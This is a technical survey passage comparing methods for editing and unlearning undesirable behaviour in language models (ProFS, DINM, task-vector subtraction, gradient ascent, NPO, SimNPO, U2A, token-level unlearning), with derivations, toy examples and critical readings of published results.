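To check whether the scores locate unaligned knowledge, a control selected weights at random instead of by score. It again used AdvExtent, with adversarial text added to each request.

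| Llama 2 7B | Attack success rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.08% | 57.54% |
| CKU with random selection | 2.16% | 57.42% |
| CKU with scored selection | 1.20% | 57.85% |

The paper presents this as support for the score, and describes the loss of general ability with random selection as considerable. The results are much closer than that suggests. The percentages correspond to a test set of 417 requests, so the three rates represent 17, 9 and 5 successful attacks. Random selection reduced successful attacks by eight and the scored version by twelve, a difference of four requests. Even in the case most favourable to the score, where all five attacks that beat the scored version also beat the random one, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would arise by chance one time in eight.

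Accuracy also differed little between random and scored selection. Compared with the original model, it fell by 0.12 points with random selection and rose by 0.31 with scored selection, presumably by luck. In its main results, the same paper reports an attack success rate of 1.68% and an accuracy of 57.51% for CKU on the same model and tests, which means seven successful attacks instead of five and an accuracy 0.34 points lower. Two reports of the same method thus differ in accuracy by nearly as much as scored and random selection do (0.43 points). The score may well help, but showing this would take several runs with different random seeds and a larger set of attacks.

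Random selection had no effect in the pruning experiments, but it produced most of the effect here, where the selected weights were trained. Pruning a weight can only remove what it already does, and most weights contribute very little to any particular response. Gradient training can change what almost any large set of weights does, and can even make them suppress a response they didn't contribute to. A comparison with random weights is therefore a much harder test for a method that trains the weights it selects than for one that deletes them.

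## Editing whole layers or directions instead of single weights

Ranking weights individually can miss a behaviour that depends on many of them. For example, thousands of neurons in an MLP layer may each add a little of the same vector to the residual stream, without any single weight ranking highly. Some methods therefore use negative responses to find a larger target, such as a direction in the hidden states or an entire layer, and change it as a unit. Nearly all the experiments with these methods concern toxic language or harmful requests rather than incorrect answers.

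### Projecting out a direction

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which edits a model without any gradient training. They assume that a hidden state is roughly a sum of parts with different meanings. For the negative and positive responses in pair $i$,

$$x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + Bf_i + c_i + u_i^-, \qquad x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + c_i + u_i^+.$$

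The vector $\mu$ is common to all text and mostly reflects frequent words and punctuation. The columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, and $f_i$ gives how much of each is in the negative response. Both responses share the topic $c_i$, and the last terms are noise. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the topic and leaves the toxic part, some of $\mu$, and some noise.

At each layer it edits, ProFS computes one vector per response. It puts the vectors for negative responses in the rows of $X^-$ and those for positive responses in the rows of $X^+$, then calculates

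$$T = (X^- - X^+)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right).$$

ProFS uses the average positive state as $\mu$, and the second factor removes the part of each difference that lies along it. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of $T$ then gives directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order of how much of the remaining differences they account for. ProFS keeps the first $k$ and removes them from the output matrix $W$ of the MLP layer:

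$$P = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^\top, \qquad W_{\text{edited}} = (I - P)\,W.$$

Because $(I-P)v_j = 0$, the edited layer cannot write anything in those directions, whatever its input.

Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, with frequent words along the first. Two positive responses have the states $(4,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and their negative counterparts have $(7,1)$ and $(5,1)$. Both differences are $(3,1)$. The average positive state is $(3,0)$, and removing the component along it leaves $(0,1)$ in both cases. So $v_1 = (0,1)$, and the edit turns

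$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad W_{\text{edited}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer still writes along the first dimension. If ProFS had skipped the step with $\mu$, the leading direction would have been $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. An ordinary output of $(1,0)$ would have become $(0.1, -0.3)$, which would have destroyed most of the information about frequent words.

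The same thing happened in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. Without the step, its toxicity score fell from 48.0% to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense, and its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 29.7 to 94.9. A low toxicity score can therefore result from damage to the model. With the step, toxicity was 26.8% and perplexity was 32.5.

To interpret the directions, Uppaal and colleagues found the words that each one makes more likely. In GPT-2 medium, the first two favoured swear words and insults, while the next two favoured topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues set $k$ to 2 for this model and to 10 for four larger ones. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the result above, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%.

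### Few examples and wrong labels

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO on toxic and non-toxic versions of the same texts. They prompted each edited or trained model with text openings that tend to elicit toxic language and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. The results for GPT-2 medium are averages over three samples of training pairs.

| Training pairs | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
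|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 48.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| 500, half with swapped labels | 51.4% | 28.2% | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% | 29.8 | 32.3 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved most of its effect and DPO almost none. ProFS was faster, taking 16 seconds for 500 pairs while DPO took 187. But ProFS raised perplexity by about 9%, and DPO left it almost unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues ran DPO with default settings. Allowing the model to move further from the reference might have lowered toxicity more, with a rise in perplexity similar to that of ProFS.

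Swapped labels have little effect on ProFS. Swapping the two responses in a pair turns their difference $t_i$ into $-t_i$, but the SVD's directions depend only on the sum of the matrices $t_i t_i^\top$, in which the two minus signs cancel. Mislabelling the second pair in the example changes the differences to $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The leading direction is still $(0,1)$, but the average difference is now zero, so a method based on averages could not find a direction. Mislabelling also changes $\mu$, but only slightly, because the average states of toxic and non-toxic texts point in nearly the same direction.

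This robustness complicates the claim that negative responses locate unaligned knowledge, because ProFS essentially doesn't use the information about which response is the bad one. Swapping every label would give the same edit. ProFS finds whatever distinguishes the responses in most pairs. In these data that was toxic language, but if the negative responses had also been less formal, ProFS might have removed informality too.

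Mistakes may have no common direction to find, because the mistake about John's race track and an error in algebra differ from their corrections in unrelated ways. Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on HH-Golden, a dataset that covers a broad range of preferences. Mistral 7B beat its original version in 78.2% of comparisons after editing with 500 pairs, and in 74.1% after DPO instead. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that dataset, so the difference that the pairs shared could have been GPT-4's style.

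ProFS also leaves in place what a model knows about toxic words, while changing how readily the model uses them. An edited Mistral 7B could still explain the history of a swear word. Uppaal and colleagues consider this a strength because people have legitimate reasons to ask about such words.

The toxic directions can also come from parts of the network that were not edited. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares changing weights with steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs. If a block turns $x$ into $x + F(x)$, changing the weights of $F$ leaves the incoming $x$ untouched, while steering after the block changes the whole sum. By the same reasoning, ProFS stops the edited MLP layers from adding to the hidden states in the toxic directions, but it does not remove what attention or earlier layers have already added there.

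### One denoised step of DPO

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. They consider a simplified model in which one matrix $W$ predicts the next token $y$, with a probability proportional to $\exp(w_y^\top W x)$, where $w_y$ is the output vector of that token. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss is then, up to a constant factor,

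$$-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(w_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^\top - w_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^\top\right).$$

Each negative state $x_i^-$ contains the toxic directions $B$, so the sum also contains them, mixed with $\mu$, the topics and noise. DPO can reduce the noise only by averaging over many pairs. ProFS subtracts the shared parts and uses the SVD to extract the directions that recur, which would explain why it needs fewer pairs.

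The derivation has gaps. It drops the softmax denominator terms, which cancel exactly only if the two hidden states are identical, and then ProFS would have no difference to find. The simplified model also puts the toxic directions in the input of $W$, whereas ProFS removes them from the output.

Uppaal and colleagues found better support in GPT-2. They computed DPO's first gradient for the MLP output matrices and measured how much of it lay in the directions that ProFS removes. The share was well above that for a random matrix, especially in later layers, and it rose as they used more pairs. So DPO starts by changing the weights partly along these directions. Its later steps can also make changes that a projection cannot, such as adding signals that steer the output away from toxic text. The earlier ablation study found that these signals were part of DPO's effect.

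### Retraining one layer

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), a method from 2024, works with a single harmful prompt and two responses to it, one safe and one unsafe. It passes both responses through the model and chooses the layer at which their hidden states are furthest apart:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \|h_\ell^- - h_\ell^+\|.$$

It then trains the MLP output matrix of this layer for a few steps to make the safe response more likely. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts. The negative response helps to choose the layer but is not used in training.

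The layer with the largest distance may not be the one that causes the difference, because differences can build up in the residual stream from layer to layer. If three layers each add a difference of 1 in the same direction, the distances are 1, 2 and 3, and DINM picks the last layer although all three contributed equally. Causal tracing at least measures how a hidden state affects the output, which this distance does not.

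Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, measured how well DINM works and how it affects answers to harmless requests. The "same type of attack" column in the table gives the share of adversarial prompts that received a safe response. The next column averages this share over four variations, such as a different harmful question or a different attack text. Similarity compares the edited and original models' answers to harmless instructions, and 100 would mean the same content.

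| Model | Same type of attack | Varied attacks | Similarity on harmless instructions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% → 82.9% | 33.0% → 99.4% | 3.9 | 7.89 → 1.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.4% → 96.0% | 43.5% → 86.7% | 13.6 | 7.66 → 3.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% → 81.3% | 20.6% → 74.0% | 66.2 | 7.41 → 6.69 |

Safety improved greatly, but the Llama models almost stopped giving their usual answers to harmless instructions. This damage barely showed on standard tests, where Llama 3 8B's question-answering score fell only from 64.8 to 63.0 and its summarisation score from 25.8 to 25.2.

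Lu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found a similar problem. They applied DINM to 50 harmful prompts with strong training settings and counted both unsafe and repetitive responses. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost only repetitive text, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car". Automatic safety classifiers usually rate such text as safe, so some of the gains in the table above may also come from broken output. Gentler training reduced the repetition but left more unsafe responses. Only Qwen2 7B became safe without noticeable repetition.

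Dong and colleagues edited each model for ten harmful prompts in succession and tested it on all ten after every edit. The number of unsafe or repetitive responses fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. In Ministral 8B, the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased. Even Qwen2 7B deteriorated after more than eight edits. Editing in English also gave little protection in other languages, again with Qwen2 7B as the main exception.

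Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, keeps the original MLP output matrix and trains a copy of it to give safe responses. A classifier reads the hidden state and sends only prompts that look harmful through the copy. On Llama 3 8B, this gave safe responses to 97.8% of attacks of the same type and a similarity score of 95.4. When they removed the classifier and sent every prompt through the copy, similarity fell to 6.7. Evidently, only the classifier distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. ToxEdit removes no knowledge, because the original matrix remains in the model.

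### Subtracting what a bad copy learned

Weight arithmetic needs no choice of layer or direction. It builds on *Editing models with task arithmetic*, which defines a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it should make the model worse. To reduce negative responses, developers fine-tune a copy to produce them and subtract the resulting change from the original weights $\theta_0$:

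$$\tau = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau.$$

If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in the copy, editing with $\lambda = 1$ sets it to 0.47. This should work when the change is small enough that its effects are roughly linear, because the opposite change then has roughly the opposite effect, but it may not work for larger changes.

*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which models still gave many harmful responses after plain subtraction. Its method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), trains the bad copy with three losses before subtracting. The first trains it to give the harmful response to each harmful prompt, as in the plain version. The second trains it to answer each prompt with harmful responses that belong to other prompts. The third makes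 its answers to ordinary prompts differ from the original model's, in the hope that subtraction will reverse this change.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 judging which responses were harmful. Gradient ascent, included for comparison, trains the model directly to make harmful responses less likely.

| Method | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Perplexity, ordinary prompts |
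|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Plain subtraction | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| SKU without mismatched responses | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the push on ordinary prompts | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 |
| Full SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 |

Most of the improvement came from the mismatched responses. A copy that answers a question about hacking with advice on smuggling has not learned how to hack, so SKU seems to subtract a general tendency to write harmful text more than knowledge of particular topics. The extra loss may also have helped simply by making the weight change larger, which Liu and colleagues could have tested by scaling the plain task vector to the same size.

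The reasoning behind the push on ordinary prompts is doubtful. The original model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so a small step in either direction increases it by about the same amount. Subtracting the copy's change should therefore not bring the answers closer to the original ones. Perplexity rose from 24.9 to 30.5 without this loss, so the loss helped, but probably for another reason.

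SKU's low perplexity also shows only that its output is fluent. Another score measures how closely answers to ordinary prompts resemble the original model's. The original model scores 0.85, SKU $-1.21$ and plain subtraction $-1.34$, so by this measure SKU preserved the model's answers only slightly better than plain subtraction. Liu and colleagues did not test SKU against jailbreaks either.

A bad copy also learns things that have nothing to do with harm, such as the format of the training examples, and plain subtraction removes those too. Fierro and Roger's contrastive weight steering deals with this by training one copy on the desired behaviour, $\theta_+$, and another on its opposite, $\theta_-$:

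$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

In a toy example, a model has one weight for format and one for harmfulness, both starting at zero. Training on harmful responses moves them to $(1,1)$, and training on safe responses in the same format moves them to $(1,-1)$. Subtracting only the harmful change from the original weights gives $(-1,-1)$, which disrupts the format. Adding the contrastive difference (the safe change minus the harmful change) gives $(0,-2)$, which changes only the harmfulness weight.

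Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested a version that changes only MLP output matrices. They trained two copies of the model, one to begin its responses to harmful requests with a refusal and the other to begin by complying. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit raised refusals of requests about crime from 42.2% to 86.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 15.4%. When they allowed changes only to the matrix columns that most affected refusal, the model refused 83.6% of requests about crime and only 2.6% of harmless ones. The restriction did not help with sexual content. Both versions refused about 64% of the harmful requests, but the restricted one refused more of the harmless requests, 7.2% compared with 3.8%. Since the copies learned only how to begin a response, neither version targets the knowledge needed to complete a harmful one.

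### Choosing a target

Each method makes a different assumption about where unaligned knowledge is stored. ProFS assumes that many bad responses share a few directions. DINM assumes that editing a single layer is enough to redirect the model. Weight arithmetic allows the behaviour to depend on weights anywhere in the model, but assumes that the weight change that removes the behaviour is the opposite of the change that strengthens it.

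As with edits to single facts, a successful edit does not confirm the assumption behind it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports on models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further fine-tuning could largely restore the old behaviour, but it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%, so the models must have recovered the behaviour through other changes.

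ProFS is a sensible choice for someone with a few dozen to a few hundred pairs, unreliable labels and little compute, if the bad responses have an obvious trait in common. The user can easily check that each direction captures this trait by looking at the words most closely associated with the direction. A developer who has thousands of clean pairs and can accept almost no loss of fluency may prefer DPO.

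DINM needs the least data, so it could be useful as a quick patch for one known attack. Safety scores and standard tests can both miss serious damage, so users should read the edited model's answers to harmless requests before deploying it. DINM is a poor choice for correcting many problems one after another, and on a model like Llama 3 8B it seems usable only with a classifier that limits when the edit applies.

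Weight arithmetic requires fine-tuning one or two copies of the model, for which Liu and colleagues used four large GPUs. But it can handle behaviour that isn't confined to a single layer or direction, and developers can adjust the strength of the edit afterwards without more training. Kasliwal and colleagues computed the weight change once, then tried different values of $\alpha$ while limiting how many harmless requests the model could refuse. When positive responses are available, the contrastive version should cause less unintended damage than plain subtraction.

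These methods probably all work poorly on a collection of unrelated mistakes. The mistakes are unlikely to share a direction or a layer, and a copy of the model trained on them may learn the individual wrong answers without any general change worth subtracting. Training the model directly on the responses is more promising in this case, but how well it works depends heavily on the loss function.

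## The unlearning loss: which responses, which tokens, which objective

A developer can also train a model directly to make its negative responses less likely, without first choosing a layer or a direction. The simplest loss for this ruins the model if training continues for long, and most later methods try to limit the damage. They differ in how quickly the gradient from a response shrinks, which responses they train against, and which tokens in those responses they target.

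### Gradient ascent as cheap alignment

Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for responses that the model should give. Gradient ascent raises the same quantity for responses that it should not give. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) proposed unlearning as an inexpensive form of alignment. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs good responses, which people often have to write. Bad responses cost much less to collect, because users report them and testers can search for them automatically. Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with a small budget should first stop the harmful answers. They report that unlearning achieved better alignment than reinforcement learning while using only 2% as much computing time.

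The full loss has three parts. The first applies gradient ascent to harmful responses, the second trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated harmless text, and the third keeps the model's token probabilities on ordinary prompts close to the original ones. With only the first and third parts, the share of harmful responses from Llama 2 7B fell from 54% to 2% on the training prompts and from 51.5% to 1% on new ones.

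Most of the new responses were blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accept this because their data contains no examples of good responses to harmful prompts. The low rates therefore mean that the model stopped answering such prompts, which is useful but only weak evidence about what it still knows.

They also applied the method to wrong answers, and acknowledged that it might work on new questions without removing any false belief. The questions behind the wrong answers were deliberately misleading, while the questions the model should still answer were straightforward. A model could therefore succeed by learning to tell the two kinds apart and giving no proper answer to the misleading ones.

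Ascent is also hard to stop at the right time. When Yao and colleagues used it alone on the small model OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful responses had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still wrote harmful text. After about 1,000 batches it no longer did, but it could no longer answer ordinary questions either. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed the word "Answer" over and over.

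### Why ascent runs away, and how NPO slows it

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Lowering a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the ascent loss by 2.3, and so does lowering it from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-11}$, although no user would notice the second change.

Nor does the gradient fade as training succeeds. If $z_y$ is the score of token $y$ before the softmax and $p_y$ is its probability, then

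$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y.$$

In ordinary training, this derivative shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches one. Gradient ascent lowers $p_y$ instead, so the derivative grows towards one and is largest when the model has almost no chance of producing the token. The weights therefore keep changing, which can also change the model's predictions on other text that depends on them.

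NPO, the loss in ALLO's forgetting stage, adds a brake. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$ be the probability of the negative response relative to the starting model. Without its positive half, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$. Multiplying by the constant $2/\beta$, which ALLO omits, and writing out $\sigma$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right).$$

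This loss cannot fall below zero. The reference model is fixed, so $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}\,\nabla r}{1 + r^\beta} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

The last term is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent scaled by a factor that depends on how far the response's probability has already fallen. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, about 0.77 at $r = 0.01$, and about 0.18 at $r = 10^{-10}$. Such small values of $r$ are common because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole responses. If every token in a 100-token response becomes a fifth less likely, $r$ falls to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

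A larger $\beta$ makes the factor shrink sooner as $r$ falls. At $\beta = 1$, the factor for $r = 0.01$ is only 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for every $r$, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that, under ascent, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. As a rough illustration, suppose that a step at full strength lowers $\log r$ by 1. Ascent takes $\log r$ to $-100$ after 100 steps and $-1{,}000$ after 1,000, while NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ takes it to about $-29$ and $-53$. NPO's updates never stop completely, so developers still have to decide when to end training.

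Zhang and colleagues tested both losses on TOFU, a benchmark in which Llama 2 7B first learns 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of the authors. Researchers can train a second model without those authors for comparison. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and this second model on the forget set, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With 10% of the authors to forget, ascent's forget quality rose briefly but stayed below 0.05, then collapsed along with the model's general ability. NPO with a retain term was the only method to score above 0.05 while keeping most of that ability.

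A pass means only that the test found no clear difference. The test also needs a retrained model, which does not exist for a mistake such as John's race track.

### Retain terms

Nearly every practical method adds a second loss on examples that should stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

One common retain term is the ordinary training loss on acceptable responses. Combining it with gradient ascent is called GradDiff. Another retain term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's token probabilities and the current model's, which is zero when they match. Yao and colleagues found that the ordinary training loss did not preserve normal answers well and that the KL divergence worked best.

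They also found that the format of the retain data matters. If the harmful examples are questions and answers but the retain examples are passages from books, the model can learn to react to the format alone and treat every question as harmful.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain term's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, forgetting and general ability both improved, and forgetting declined only at higher values. They attribute this to the retain term preserving sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. The model then gives fluent but incorrect answers about the forgotten authors, much like a model that never learned about them. That is ideal for TOFU, but in a product that answers medical questions, a fluent incorrect answer would be a new negative response.

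Retain data mainly protect the topics they cover. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) used NPO to stop models from refusing one kind of request, with the refusals as negative responses. After Mistral 7B unlearned its refusals on general safety, its refusal rate on test prompts about bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. The model's MMLU score changed by only about a point, so a standard check would have missed the damage. Adding refusals from the other topics to the retain set raised the rate to 56.5%. For cybersecurity, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 10%, and the retain data restored it completely.

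### SimNPO: dropping the reference model

Because every response starts at $r = 1$, NPO's factor is close to 1 for all of them early in training. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO therefore behaves much like plain gradient ascent at first, and can do lasting damage before the factor shrinks enough to slow the updates. The initial factor is also the same for a response that was already unlikely as for one the model has memorized.

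Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and uses the average log probability per token. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The margin $\gamma$ demands stronger forgetting, but Fan and colleagues usually set it to zero because a larger value tends to harm the model. If $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token, the gradient is then

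$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.95, while one at 0.2 gets 0.33. These factors differ from the first step, when NPO would give both responses a factor of 1. Dividing by $|y|$ also stops a long response from dominating just because its gradient sums over more tokens.

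Response length seems to affect how well NPO forgets. On TOFU with 5% of the authors to forget, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half. Fan and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 on artificial sequences whose length they could set. When both methods forgot five-token sequences as well as a retrained model would, NPO damaged the retained sequences more than SimNPO did.

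On all the TOFU answers together, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79, with almost equal general scores. Both forget-quality values are far above 0.05, so the gap is weak evidence that SimNPO is better. The results on MUSE, a benchmark of books and news articles, are more convincing. On questions about material the model should have kept, it scored 67.0 before unlearning books, 48.3 after unlearning them with SimNPO, and 23.7 after unlearning them with NPO.

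Published SimNPO results may not all come from the same training setup. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, while Fan and colleagues add a retain term in their experiments.

### Which responses to unlearn

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* that unlearning every response people have marked as negative can make alignment worse. They took random groups of 32 negative responses from each of three datasets, unlearned each group separately in LLaMA 2, and measured the change in the average reward-model score of its responses. Unlearning some groups raised the score, and unlearning others lowered it.

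A first-order calculation shows how this can happen. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $g$ the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ at $\theta_0$. Suppose we unlearn one response by ascent with strength $\omega$, and hold the weights back with the penalty $\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$. The minimum is where the two forces balance, so

$$\omega g + 2(\theta - \theta_0) \approx 0, \qquad \theta - \theta_0 \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,g, \qquad \Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J \cdot g.$$

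Suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects the reward, with $\nabla J = (1, 0)$. At $\omega = 1$, unlearning a response with $g = (-2, 1)$ raises the reward by 1, while unlearning one with $g = (2, 1)$ lowers it by 1. The second response may well be bad, but the weights that make it likely also help produce better responses.

The groups that hurt when unlearned tended to contain many acceptable tokens. Feng and colleagues scored each token with a reward model and calculated the share in each group that scored below average. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, unlearning a group mostly helped if this share was above about 60% and mostly hurt if it was lower. Labeling a whole response "negative" is therefore often too coarse, because much of its text can be worth keeping.

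Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), chooses a weight $\omega_i$ for each negative response by solving two linked problems. The inner problem unlearns the responses with given weights:

$$\theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \omega_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i) + \lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

The outer problem looks for the weights that lead to the best model:

$$\min_\omega\; -J(\theta^*(\omega)) + c \sum_i \sqrt{\omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1.$$

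The square roots make a short list of responses preferable, because the sum is 10 when the weight is spread equally over 100 responses and 1 when it is all on one.

Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every possible set of weights. U2A instead estimates each response's gain from gradients, as in the calculation above, and starts with the 1,000 to 2,000 responses with the highest estimated gains. It unlearns them, adds the next best ones, and adjusts the weights in favour of the responses that help most. It repeats this until the improvement is negligible.

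The table gives attack success rates on SafeRLHF, using one of the paper's four measures. Before unlearning, the rate was 0.837 for LLaMA 2 and 0.848 for LLaMA 3.

| Loss | LLaMA 2, all negative responses | LLaMA 2, with U2A | LLaMA 3, all negative responses | LLaMA 3, with U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.792 | 0.112 | 0.829 | 0.162 |
| Ascent with retain term | 0.815 | 0.089 | 0.829 | 0.103 |
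| NPO | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.860 | 0.698 |

Selection made a huge difference to ascent but a much smaller one to NPO, possibly because NPO kept the model close to where it started. But the figures for ascent without selection are suspicious, because ascent barely had an effect here, while Yao and colleagues almost eliminated harmful responses with it. Feng and colleagues took the settings for the existing methods from earlier papers but tuned the learning rate of the U2A versions for each model and dataset, so some of the gain may come from stronger training.

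A separate experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset about helpfulness, better isolates the effect of selection. It compared training on the responses with the highest estimated gains to training in the same way on an equal number of random ones. The selected responses led to higher rewards, and their advantage grew with the number of responses. Selecting responses by estimated gain therefore helps, but this experiment doesn't measure how much of the drop in the table is due to selection.

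U2A also depends on positive responses more than its description suggests. It needs a reward model to estimate $J$, and reward models normally learn from comparisons between better and worse responses. DPO, which trains on such pairs directly, was safer, with an attack success rate of zero on both models. On LLaMA 3, ascent with U2A beat GPT-4 in 21.3% of helpfulness comparisons, slightly more than DPO's 19.1%, but it had 27,351 negative responses, whereas DPO had 12,227 pairs. When Feng and colleagues added positive responses to U2A, its average reward rose from 1.1 to 2.4.

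### Which tokens to unlearn

If unlearning some negative responses harms the model because they contain acceptable tokens, the loss could skip those tokens. ALLO does this with a second model that corrects the response. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) separates unwanted words from general ones and applies its forgetting loss only to the unwanted words.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, score tokens without a second model. Their method, TokenUnlearn, measures how much each token's probability depends on the knowledge in the prompt. It runs the model on the prompt $x$ and again on a copy $\tilde x$ with all the nouns masked, then computes

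$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid \tilde x, y_{<i})\right|.$$

Suppose a question asks which language an author writes in. If masking the nouns lowers the probability of "English" from 0.9 to 0.3, that token scores 1.1. If the probability of "in" falls from 0.95 to 0.94, that token scores 0.01.

The second part of the score is the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Wu and Zhou include it to catch facts the model has learned only weakly. They scale both parts to between 0 and 1, weight $\Delta_i$ by 0.7 and the entropy by 0.3, and apply the unlearning loss only to the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each example.

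The masking step has a weakness on TOFU, where it covers only the question. An answer may repeat the author's name before stating the fact, as in "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English", so the model can see the name when it predicts "English". The name could then get a high score and the language a low one, and the entropy would not correct this for a fact the model knows well.

Even so, selecting tokens improved every loss that Wu and Zhou tried. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on TOFU, where the model had to forget 10% of the authors. The scores measure how much of the exact answers can be extracted from the model. Before unlearning, they were 0.812 on the forget set and 0.836 on the retain set.

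| Loss | Forget set, all tokens | Forget set, selected tokens | Retain set, all tokens | Retain set, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.163 | 0.072 | 0.418 | 0.630 |
| NPO | 0.214 | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.658 |
| Weighted ascent | 0.126 | 0.095 | 0.642 | 0.679 |

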